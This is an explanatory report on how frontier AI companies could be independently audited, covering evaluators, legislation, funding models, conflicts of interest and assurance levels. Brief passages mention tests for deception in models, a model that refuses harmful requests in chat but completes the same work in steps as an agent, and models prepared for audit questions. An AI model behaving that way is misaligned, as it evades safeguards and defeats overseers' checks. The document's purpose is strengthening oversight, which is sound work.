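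Unlike the other candidates, the European Union has legal power over AI developers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of the most capable general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and impose fines. It has only been able to use these powers since August 2026, so it has not had time to build much of a record. The Commission's AI Office also pays for outside expertise, including a contract with METR for advice on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. METR also receives money from the UK institute, so the public and private candidates are not entirely separate.

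### Outside raters and the lesson of ESG scores

Organisations that rate AI companies can do so without the companies' permission. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies on areas such as risk assessment and plans for controlling very capable systems. The panel uses public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI both received the highest grade, a C+. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much companies disclose, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. In its 2025 edition, the average score was about 40, and IBM scored highest with 95.

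Stanford's researchers measure openness, and a company can be very open about a model that is far too weak to be dangerous. IBM's score therefore does not mean that it is the safest AI company, or even that FLI's panel, which did not grade IBM, would grade it well. Wang and colleagues scored companies on the 2023 White House commitments, using another set of measures, and put OpenAI first.

Investors have had the same trouble for years with ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared the ratings that six major agencies gave to the same companies. A correlation of 1 would mean that two agencies' scores rose and fell perfectly together, and 0 would mean no linear relationship between them. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. Squaring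 a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other can account for:

$$0.54^2 \approx 0.29$$

So someone who knows one agency's ratings can typically account for less than a third of the variation in another's.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon then divided the disagreement into three sources:

| Source of disagreement | Share | What it would look like in AI ratings |
|---|---|---|
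| Measurement: agencies assess the same thing with different indicators | 56% | One rater gives credit for having a whistleblowing policy, another counts the complaints that staff make |
| Scope: agencies assess different things | 38% | One rater includes openness about training data, another leaves it out |
| Weight: agencies give the same things different importance | 6% | One rater counts cybersecurity double |

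People who dislike a rating often want to change its weights, but weights accounted for only a small share of the disagreement between ESG ratings. Most of it came from choices about indicators, a detail of the method that few readers examine. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found a "rater effect", in which an agency with a good overall opinion of a company tended to score it well on individual categories too.

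AI raters will probably disagree at least as much as ESG agencies do, because ESG agencies can start from some common quantities, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide, while AI raters have few agreed units and rely heavily on what the companies choose to publish. A reader should therefore treat an overall grade as one rater's opinion. Averaging several grades would not help much, because the average of an openness score and a safety planning score doesn't measure anything in particular. The individual indicators are more useful. An auditor can use them to list what each company has published, note where two raters disagree about the same fact, and ask the company for the document that would settle it.

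### The candidates compared

| Candidate | Technical skill | Legal power to demand evidence | Capacity | Dependence on the companies | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, SecureBio) | High, often in one field | None | Small; METR has six people inside Anthropic | METR takes no fees, but needs access and free model use | METR has published findings against a company |
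| Commercial firms (Accenture, Schellman, UL Solutions, Vals AI) | Strong on processes or products; few specialists in frontier models | None beyond the contract | Very large to small | Fees, and sometimes other business | Long in other industries, short in frontier AI |
| UK AISI and US CAISI | High, with access to classified knowledge | None | About £66 million a year in the UK, much less in the US | No fees, but companies can refuse access | Both found problems that developers then addressed |
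| European AI Office | Partly bought in | Strong | Can appoint outside experts | Low | Too new to judge |
| Outside raters (FLI, Stanford) | Varies | None | Small | Low, but they rely on what companies disclose | Regular public grades, little verification |

Much of the rest of the table follows from the column on legal power. An auditor who can't demand evidence has to stay on good enough terms with the company to be invited back, even if the company isn't paying. Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, but the company's employees may be reluctant to help. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this.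 One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

### Laws that would require or license audits

Lawmakers can give auditors power by requiring companies to be audited, by deciding who may audit them, or by rewarding companies that volunteer for an audit. US lawmakers are trying all three.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits. A yearly schedule works better for checking a company's processes than for checking its models, which a developer may replace several times between audits.

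Two Californian bills from 2025 deal with the auditors themselves. As introduced, SB 813 would have had the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence against some claims for injury or damage. That defence would have given developers a strong incentive to get certified, but also a reason to look for the organisation with the easiest test. AB 1405 proposed a public register where AI auditors would enrol and people could report auditors' misconduct. Enrolment would show buyers who claims to be an auditor, but not whether that auditor is competent.

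Other states are exploring independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check whether AI systems meet safety outcomes the government sets. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model, reports that Virginia ordered a formal study of it in April 2026 and that Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May.

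In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal law under which CAISI would license IVOs to monitor frontier models for catastrophic risk. An IVO that found a serious breach would notify the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states, who could ask a court to intervene. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, proposed in the House of Representatives, also relies on licensed IVOs. They would judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026, *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*). Developers would also have to let outside evaluators work inside the company, according to a Politico report that Rubio-Licht cites. OpenAI backs the proposal, but it would need to pass both chambers before it became binding.

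The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out when a company needs an outside assessment. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, treat the code as a sign that regulators accept the value of these assessments. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with two main exceptions. A company can skip the outside test if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. Because so few specialists are available, the second exception could cover many cases, and a regulator should ask for evidence of the search.

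Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a standards body that would test advanced models before release, Rubio-Licht reports, citing CNN. The idea came from an essay that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. American law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can overrule its decisions. Members of an AI body without that legal backing could leave when they disliked a result.

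### Private or public auditors

The best arguments for private auditors are that they can hire skilled people and move quickly. Governments struggle to match the salaries that AI companies pay, and their testing programmes can take longer to set up than a model stays on the market. Several private bodies can also try different methods, which is useful when nobody knows which one works. Freedman and Hadfield add that a market for verification could draw expertise out of the AI companies and let insurers price the risks. Private inspection has worked before. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. That association was the beginning of today's TÜV inspection bodies.

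The boiler owners had good reason to want strict inspectors, because an explosion destroyed their own property and killed their own workers. But most of the harm from a catastrophic AI failure would fall on people who never dealt with the developer. A developer gains from a certificate whether or not the inspection was strict, so competition among private auditors could easily reward leniency. A public auditor doesn't need to win clients. It can also see classified material, and at least in principle it answers to the people who would bear the harm.

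The American record on public auditors is fairly discouraging. CAISI has had little money and no power over developers, and it answers to an administration that prefers companies to police themselves. If only a public body could do audits, one new minister could also weaken every audit in the country at once. METR, a private body, did not need any American official to approve its findings about Anthropic.

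Licensed private verifiers are an attempt to combine the two, with private experts doing the work and the state supplying the power. The design is reasonable, but its most prominent supporters are not independent of one another, so their agreement should count as roughly one opinion. Freedman runs Fathom, which helps to fund AVERI, the research institute that Brundage co-founded to promote frontier AI auditing, and Hadfield is one of AVERI's advisers, as Brundage discloses in *The Launch of AVERI*.

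The proposals differ on who decides what is safe enough and on what happens after a failed audit. Fathom reports that CAISI would set the safety outcomes that verifiers check under the June draft and Anthropic's policy proposal, while OpenAI would have CAISI set only the audit methods and let developers hire their own auditors. After a failed audit, Anthropic would let the government block a dangerous model, the June draft would have officials go to court, and OpenAI would give the government an advisory role. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without further measures, such as a duty to fix what they find. On that view, whether anyone has to act on the report matters more than whether the auditor is public or private.

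The state should probably set the standard and have the power to demand evidence, and private specialists should do most of the technical work. The EU is closest to this arrangement. In the United States, CAISI would need far more than its 2024 budget to license and supervise an auditing profession.

### Matching the auditor to the question

Who should check whether a company kept a promise depends on the promise. Accountants or a certification firm can check sums of money, staff numbers, dates and whether a procedure exists. OpenAI's pledge of computing power would need both accountants, to establish how much compute the company had secured by July 2023, and AI researchers, to decide which projects counted as alignment. A claim about how models behave needs a specialist such as Apollo Research or METR from the start. For carbon removal, the company should hire people who measure carbon,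 and they don't need to know about AI.

It is harder to have a private auditor judge whether the company did enough, because neither the company nor an evaluator that sells the tests should choose the standard. A government institute or regulator is best placed to set it, and specialists can then measure how far the company falls short. Where no public standard exists, an auditor can use a published one, such as AEF-1's 20 working days, and cite its source. Outside raters can show what other companies do, which is often the most persuasive evidence that a company could do more.

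None of the candidates has much experience with the third question, whether a programme made a difference. Answering it requires people who estimate causes and effects for a living, such as economists and evaluators of public programmes, and specialists who understand the models. The nearest example is METR's November assessment, which tried to estimate how much of Anthropic's faster progress was caused by AI. METR had access to internal data and staff, but reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Studying a single company also provides no comparison group. A government institute that tests models from several developers could compare those that adopted a safeguard with those that didn't. It may therefore be the best place for this work, provided that the developers let it keep and use the data.

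## Paying, choosing and supervising the auditor

A skilled auditor can still give a biased verdict if the company it audits controls its income, its access or its staff's job prospects. In most audit markets, the audited company picks the auditor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it. AI companies also decide what an evaluator may see, and some evaluators' staff may later want to work for those companies.

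### How dependence biases a verdict

The bias can start before anyone has looked at any evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has weak safeguards and approaches four honest auditors. Each has a 30% chance of concluding, in good faith and independently of the others, that the safeguards are adequate. If early conversations reveal which way each auditor leans, the company can get a pass whenever at least one of the four is lenient, and the chance of that is

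$$1 - 0.7^4 \approx 0.76$$

The company has raised its chance of a pass from 30% to 76% without anyone telling a lie.

Payment also gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. An auditor that fails the company may lose the fees for future annual audits, and a reputation for leniency can bring in other clients. The auditor can usually favour the company without falsifying anything, because it decides which questions to ask, whether a doubtful result counts as a failure and how strongly to word a warning. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for a broader endorsement.

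Several AI evaluators take no fees but still need companies to invite them back, so companies often have more influence over evaluators through access than through payment. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free computing power "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release.

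An evaluator who hopes to join the company being evaluated next year also has a personal reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the evaluator's current employer has no such reason.

### The Gujarat experiment

Economists have tested how much these incentives matter in an industry where somebody could check the auditors' findings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

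Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. The plants in the study chose and paid private audit firms, which visited three times a year to measure pollutants in waste water and chimney gases. The system already had the kinds of safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification. The system still worked badly. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

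The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges that never competed for these audits repeated a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, typically about 10 days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
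4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. The researchers could therefore compare what auditors reported with what was really coming out of the pipes and chimneys in both groups:

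| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap (false reports of compliance) | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules removed about 80% of the false reports without replacing bad auditors with good ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. This is a reason to doubt that hiring people of integrity would solve the problem.

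A separate survey about six months after the last audits also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants probably cleaned up because an honest report was likely to bring them a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was up to 1.5 times the limit.

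The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting, because a few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the fall. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, their estimate of the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. They also tested the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but they had not randomised its timing.

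Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the package depends on the others. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can still bribe a well-paid auditor. If plants can still choose their auditors, repeat checks have to outweigh the benefit to an auditor of being known as lenient. By an estimate they call tentative, the whole package cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. They also warn that two years may be too short to see how people would learn to cheat the new system, for example through collusion between the colleges and the auditors.

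### What carries over to AI

Random assignment and fixed pay would be the easiest parts to copy. A body outside the AI companies could keep a list of qualified auditors, draw one at random for each audit and pay it the same whatever it found. The main difficulty is that there may be too few auditors to draw from. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but a draw among specialists in biological risk might include only three, and a company could get to know them all. Even a draw from three would stop the company from picking the most lenient.

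Repeat checks would work for some of an AI auditor's work. A second team can rerun a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks if the company has kept an unchanged copy of the model and the first team recorded its prompts, tools and time limits. The second team can also recount safety staff or go through the computing logs again. Paying auditors for accuracy is also feasible for this kind of work.

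A risk report is different because it ends in a judgement, such as that the risk of catastrophe is very low. If two auditors disagree about that, no measurement can show who is right, and waiting for a catastrophe to find out is unacceptable. Paying auditors for accuracy could even do harm here, because without a true value to compare their reports with, whoever pays them would have to reward agreement with other experts. Auditors would then learn to write what they expected the others to write.

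A supervisor can still check parts of a judgement by verifying the facts the auditor relied on, rerunning the tests, and then giving a second team the same evidence without revealing the first team's verdict. If the teams disagree, readers should see both conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, supports something close to this in an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to admit several organisations and let them share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's employees.

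The size of the Gujarat effect probably doesn't carry over to AI audits. Many of the Gujarat auditors seem to have charged less than a real measurement costs and made up the numbers, and there is no comparable evidence against AI evaluators. If AI evaluators are biased, the bias is more likely to be in the scope and wording of their reports, where it may be smaller but is harder to detect. The result on pollution is easier to apply to AI. An honest AI audit with no penalty behind it could have as little effect as an honest reading at a plant slightly over the limit.

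### Enron and the supervision of auditors

Financial auditors also make judgements that nobody can check by repeating a measurement, and the United States has supervised them closely since the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was then one of the world's largest accounting firms, and it earned millions more from Enron in consulting fees. According to Koivula and Tlaie, Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions when Enron collapsed, and Andersen soon went out of business too. Even without the consulting fees, which are usually blamed, Andersen would have had an audit fee to lose.

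Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the other services auditors may sell to the companies they audit and created a supervisor, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB is a private nonprofit corporation that answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. It decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects samples of their work, investigates misconduct and imposes fines.

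Under the act, a listed company still hires and pays its own auditor, but a committee of its board must now do the hiring, rather than the managers who prepare the accounts. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

The PCAOB found that in 46% of the audits it inspected for 2023 and 39% for 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. These figures overstate the problem across all audits, because inspectors deliberately pick many risky ones, and an opinion based on too little evidence can still be correct. But the rates are still high after two decades of supervision.

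Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. An inspector of this kind can use the auditor's working papers to check whether it saw the evidence it cites, followed up contrary results, and softened its conclusion after a call from the company, all without needing to know whether the model is safe. Inspection is therefore a fair substitute for repeating a measurement where that can't be done. But it would take skilled people from a field that has too few, so an AI inspectorate would probably have to start with a small sample of audits.

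### Who could pay

Philanthropy and the AI companies themselves pay for most outside assessment today. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives but recommend none of them, because there is little evidence on how well they work. Every source of money gives somebody a way to influence the result:

| Who pays | Who could capture the audit | What would limit this |
|---|---|---|
| The auditee | The company, by threatening not to renew | Payment in advance, long contracts, a board committee that does the hiring |
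| The industry, through a pooled levy | The largest contributors, through the fund's board or its list of approved auditors | Compulsory payment, a board without company staff |
| Government | Ministers, or companies that lobby them | A budget fixed for several years, published reports |
| Philanthropy | Donors, especially those with shares in AI companies | Many donors, disclosure of their investments |
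| Insurers | Large clients, and the insurer's own interest in insured losses only | Laws that make developers liable for more of the harm |

Credit ratings provide some evidence about what happens when the auditee pays. Duflo and colleagues describe a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required payment in advance. This protects the fee for the current rating, but an agency can still lose the next contract. An AI company that wants to free its auditor from this pressure should therefore also commit to keeping the auditor for several years.

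Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay a levy of perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Companies that spent between $19 billion and $100 billion would each owe about $10 million to $50 million, close to what large listed companies pay for a financial audit. Six such companies would contribute between $60 million and $300 million, enough to transform a field of small nonprofits.

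The weak point is who runs the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to administer it, with input from civil society, but they suggest that the Frontier Model Forum set it up and provide the first money. The Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) describes the Forum as "industry-supported" and draws on a consensus developed with its member firms. Such a founder could write eligibility rules that exclude awkward auditors. The Gujarat experiment doesn't show how serious this danger is, because the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, and nobody has tested what happens when the polluters fund it.

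Philanthropy has let METR and others refuse company money, but Koivula and Tlaie call it unpredictable and too small to support a whole profession. It also moves the conflict of interest to the donors. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the AI Evaluator Forum's members have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires and their foundations. A donor who owns shares in a developer might prefer reassuring research, and one who fears AI might prefer alarming research. Either could influence the research by choosing which questions to fund, without interfering with any verdict.

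Brundage and colleagues consider insurers natural funders of audits, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. But this incentive stops at the policy's limit. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $2 trillion, so it has no financial reason to pay for an audit that could distinguish between the two. Koivula and Tlaie also argue that AI risks are much harder to insure than car accidents because they are global and systemic. Insurers could reasonably fund audits of ordinary failures, such as a chatbot giving customers wrong advice, while others fund audits of catastrophic risks.

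A compulsory levy, with a public body assigning the auditors, comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. It would need a law, and ministers could still pressure the public body, but the companies could not choose the auditor or stop paying it after a bad report.

### Safeguards that evaluators already use

Evaluators cannot impose a levy, so they have set their own rules to protect their independence. Some refuse payment, while others think refusing is a mistake. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models and safeguards, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges commercial developers market rates where practical, to avoid subsidising them. This is reasonable, since a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford to pay. An evaluator with many paying clients may also be more independent than one that takes no fee but depends on a single company for access.

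The AI Evaluator Forum's letter allows payment on the conditions that AI companies do not own, govern or have other significant business with the organisations that assess them from inside, and that no reward depends on what the evaluators find. Accenture's deal to promote Anthropic's tools would probably break the rule on other business. Several signatories run organisations that compete with Accenture for this work, though that doesn't make the rule wrong. The letter also calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report, neither of which an evaluator can arrange alone.

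The Forum published its more detailed standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025, according to *Governance*, a page by Transluce, the laboratory that founded and chairs the Forum. Under AEF-1, the company must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers particular conflicts, such as whether any staff on the evaluation also work for the company or its direct competitors.

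Bak-Coleman's main criticism is of the word "simultaneously", because someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. He cites one evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic who was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR still recorded a "No". He also cites Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. The report's checklist does not mention his recent employment. Scientific journals are stricter. *PNAS*, for example, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

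The METR case is less damning than it sounds, because Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures page. Readers could therefore learn of the conflict even though the checklist missed it. But disclosing the talks doesn't settle whether someone in job talks with a company should help assess it at all.

AEF-1 could also, in principle, allow a rival to control the evaluator, because its rule on control covers only the company under evaluation. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its embedded assessors. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the work. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

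One answer to the job problem is a cooling-off period, a minimum wait before someone moves between a company and its auditor. Brundage and colleagues want one in both directions. American law already has a narrow version for financial audits: a firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. However, if AI evaluators had to exclude everyone who had worked for a leading AI company in the past four years, they would lose many of the people who know where to look for problems. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses critical systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

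Two American heart associations have a policy, cited by Bak-Coleman, that lets an expert with a relevant tie to a drug company join a discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. An AI evaluator could similarly let a recent OpenAI employee explain how OpenAI's systems work but take no part in the conclusion. People who own shares in the audited company need a firmer rule, because they have a direct financial stake in the verdict. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former AI company staff often cannot sell their shares for some time, so an evaluator may have to keep a new colleague off some audits until the shares can be sold.

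Almost all of these rules are voluntary, and evaluators wrote most of them. The EU's AI Office held a workshop on what qualifications and independence it should expect of outside evaluators, and the European Commission published the results as *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. A regulator that adopted such requirements could reject an evaluation that didn't meet them, which the AI Evaluator Forum has no power to do.

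### Independence by permission

A company can set the terms of outsiders' work without paying them, owning any part of their organisation or hiring their staff. In the best-known example, Meta worked with outside academics to study how its platforms Facebook and Instagram affected people during the 2020 US election. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over what their papers said. Michael Wagner, a communication scholar who observed the project from outside, judged the research rigorous and trustworthy. But he wrote in *Science* in 2023 that the project should not be a model for later collaborations, because the academics had "independence by permission". Meta's staff handled the raw data, and Meta had decided whether the project would take place.

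Transluce's work at OpenAI has a similar structure. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot, starting in December 2026, in which Transluce will assess the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and other bad behaviour in its models. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. It keeps editorial control of its report, within limits on what it may publish. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but both belong to the organisation that it is assessing. The two sides intend to carry out a deeper assessment in 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will write its report on the pilot while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for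 the next assessment.

This doesn't mean that Transluce will be lenient with OpenAI, but its independence policy and refusal of payment can't remove the pressure. The levy that Koivula and Tlaie propose couldn't remove it either if companies could still turn away the auditor the fund had chosen. Such a fund should therefore be combined with a legal duty to admit the auditor. In Gujarat, which had a similar duty, a plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Even so, roughly 30% of the plants in the study submitted nothing in a given year, some because they disputed that the rule applied to them.

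Where no such duty exists, evaluators can at least make refusals public. Transluce has promised to report which access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. A company that expects its refusals to be published has some reason to refuse less often. Transluce's report will still omit anything it didn't know existed or decided was not worth arguing over.

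## What the auditor must see and how sure the verdict can be

Suppose two auditors both report finding no evidence that a model can help with cyberattacks. One spent three weeks sending the model prompts, and the other spent a year inside the company reading its records. The second report deserves more trust. Auditors express this difference as an assurance level, which is how confident they can be in a conclusion given the access, time and evidence behind it. Financial auditors use two levels, "limited" and "reasonable". For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues propose four, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

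### Four levels of assurance

A high level doesn't mean that a company is safe, because an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are very poor. The levels differ in how long the auditor works, what it can see and what it has to take on trust:

| Level | Time | Access to systems | Access to the organisation | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Can send prompts to several versions of one model, with and without safety filters | Organisation chart, written statements, interviews with a few key staff | Most of what the company says |
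| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Sees some of the inner workings of several systems, samples of training and test logs, and compute records | Safety documents, decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Sees everything inside every model, and monitors models and compute continuously | Any process, decision or relevant employee | That the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
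| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also has logs that reveal tampering, and checks the chips themselves | Several independent teams, with inspections at short notice | That nobody has a method of evasion unknown to the auditors |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditor would probably notice dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, or a policy that plainly contradicts the company's other documents. It would miss abilities that take more skill to draw out, models it didn't know about, and anything the company chose to hide.

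At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the company followed its release procedure. This should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results in the areas the auditor samples, but a company could still deliberately deceive the auditor. At AAL-3, auditors should catch most deliberate concealment, for example by confirming that the company has carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size. AAL-4 is for cases where even a small chance of cheating is unacceptable, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

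Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. Koivula and Tlaie's proposed levy would raise more than that, $10 million to $50 million a year from each large developer, so money is probably not the main obstacle.

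The top two levels are not yet feasible, partly for technical reasons. To rule out a hidden training run, an auditor needs a reliable account of how all of a company's chips have been used, and nobody has a well-tested way to produce one. AAL-4 also needs hardware that can prove what it has run. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried a related technique with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that lets the developer and the tester keep their material secret from each other. They tried it only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

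Some of the barriers to an AAL-3 audit are institutional. AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors, a supervisor that receives their unredacted reports, and payment from someone other than the company being audited. Even if a company opened all its systems to auditors, an audit would still fall short of AAL-3 because nobody accredits the auditors.

A single level for a whole audit can also hide differences in access. An auditor may have excellent access to a company's decision records and hardly any to its models. It is better to give each conclusion its own level, even if this makes the report harder to quote.

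### An accurate audit of the wrong thing

An auditor can correctly assess everything it examines and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

The simplest way for a company to pass an audit despite safety problems is to have only its best-behaved model audited. A developer uses many models and versions at once, and some are internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. A company can also change a system after the audit, for instance by connecting the model to a new tool or relaxing a filter. Safe components can also become unsafe when combined. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may carry out the same work in small steps as an agent. Finally, even if the public product is well protected, someone who steals poorly secured model weights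 can run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested. At least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

An auditor should ask for a list of every model in use, including internal ones, before agreeing to examine any of them. If the company won't provide a list, the auditor can still report on the model it examined but should not draw conclusions about the company as a whole.

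### Matching the evidence to the claim

To check claims about spending, an auditor needs records of money and computer time. For a pledge of compute like OpenAI's, the auditor should compare the usage logs with records the company doesn't control, such as cloud providers' invoices, because the logs alone only show what the company recorded. Accounting for compute is technically hard, so Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take such figures on trust. An auditor can still report them but must say that they are the company's figures.

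Claims about governance, such as "a senior officer signs off every release", need records from the time of the decision, including release checklists, minutes and logs of the concerns that staff raised with managers. A policy document only shows what should happen. The auditor will often check a sample of decisions, and the size of the sample limits how confident the verdict can be. Suppose that a company skips the sign-off in 5% of cases. The chance that an auditor who draws 20 cases at random finds nothing wrong is

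$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

The auditor would need to draw 59 cases to bring that chance below 5%. No developer releases 59 major models a year, so the auditor should look at every major release and sample only the minor updates. The auditor also has to draw the cases itself, because even 200 clean cases prove little if the company chose them.

To check claims about safeguards, the auditor needs to rerun some of the company's tests and add others that the company hasn't seen. Brundage and colleagues say the company shouldn't be able to watch the testing, because it could then prepare the model for the questions. They also want auditors to test models with the safeguards removed, to learn how much harm the models could do if the safeguards failed. The auditor should also confirm that the version it tested is the one customers use.

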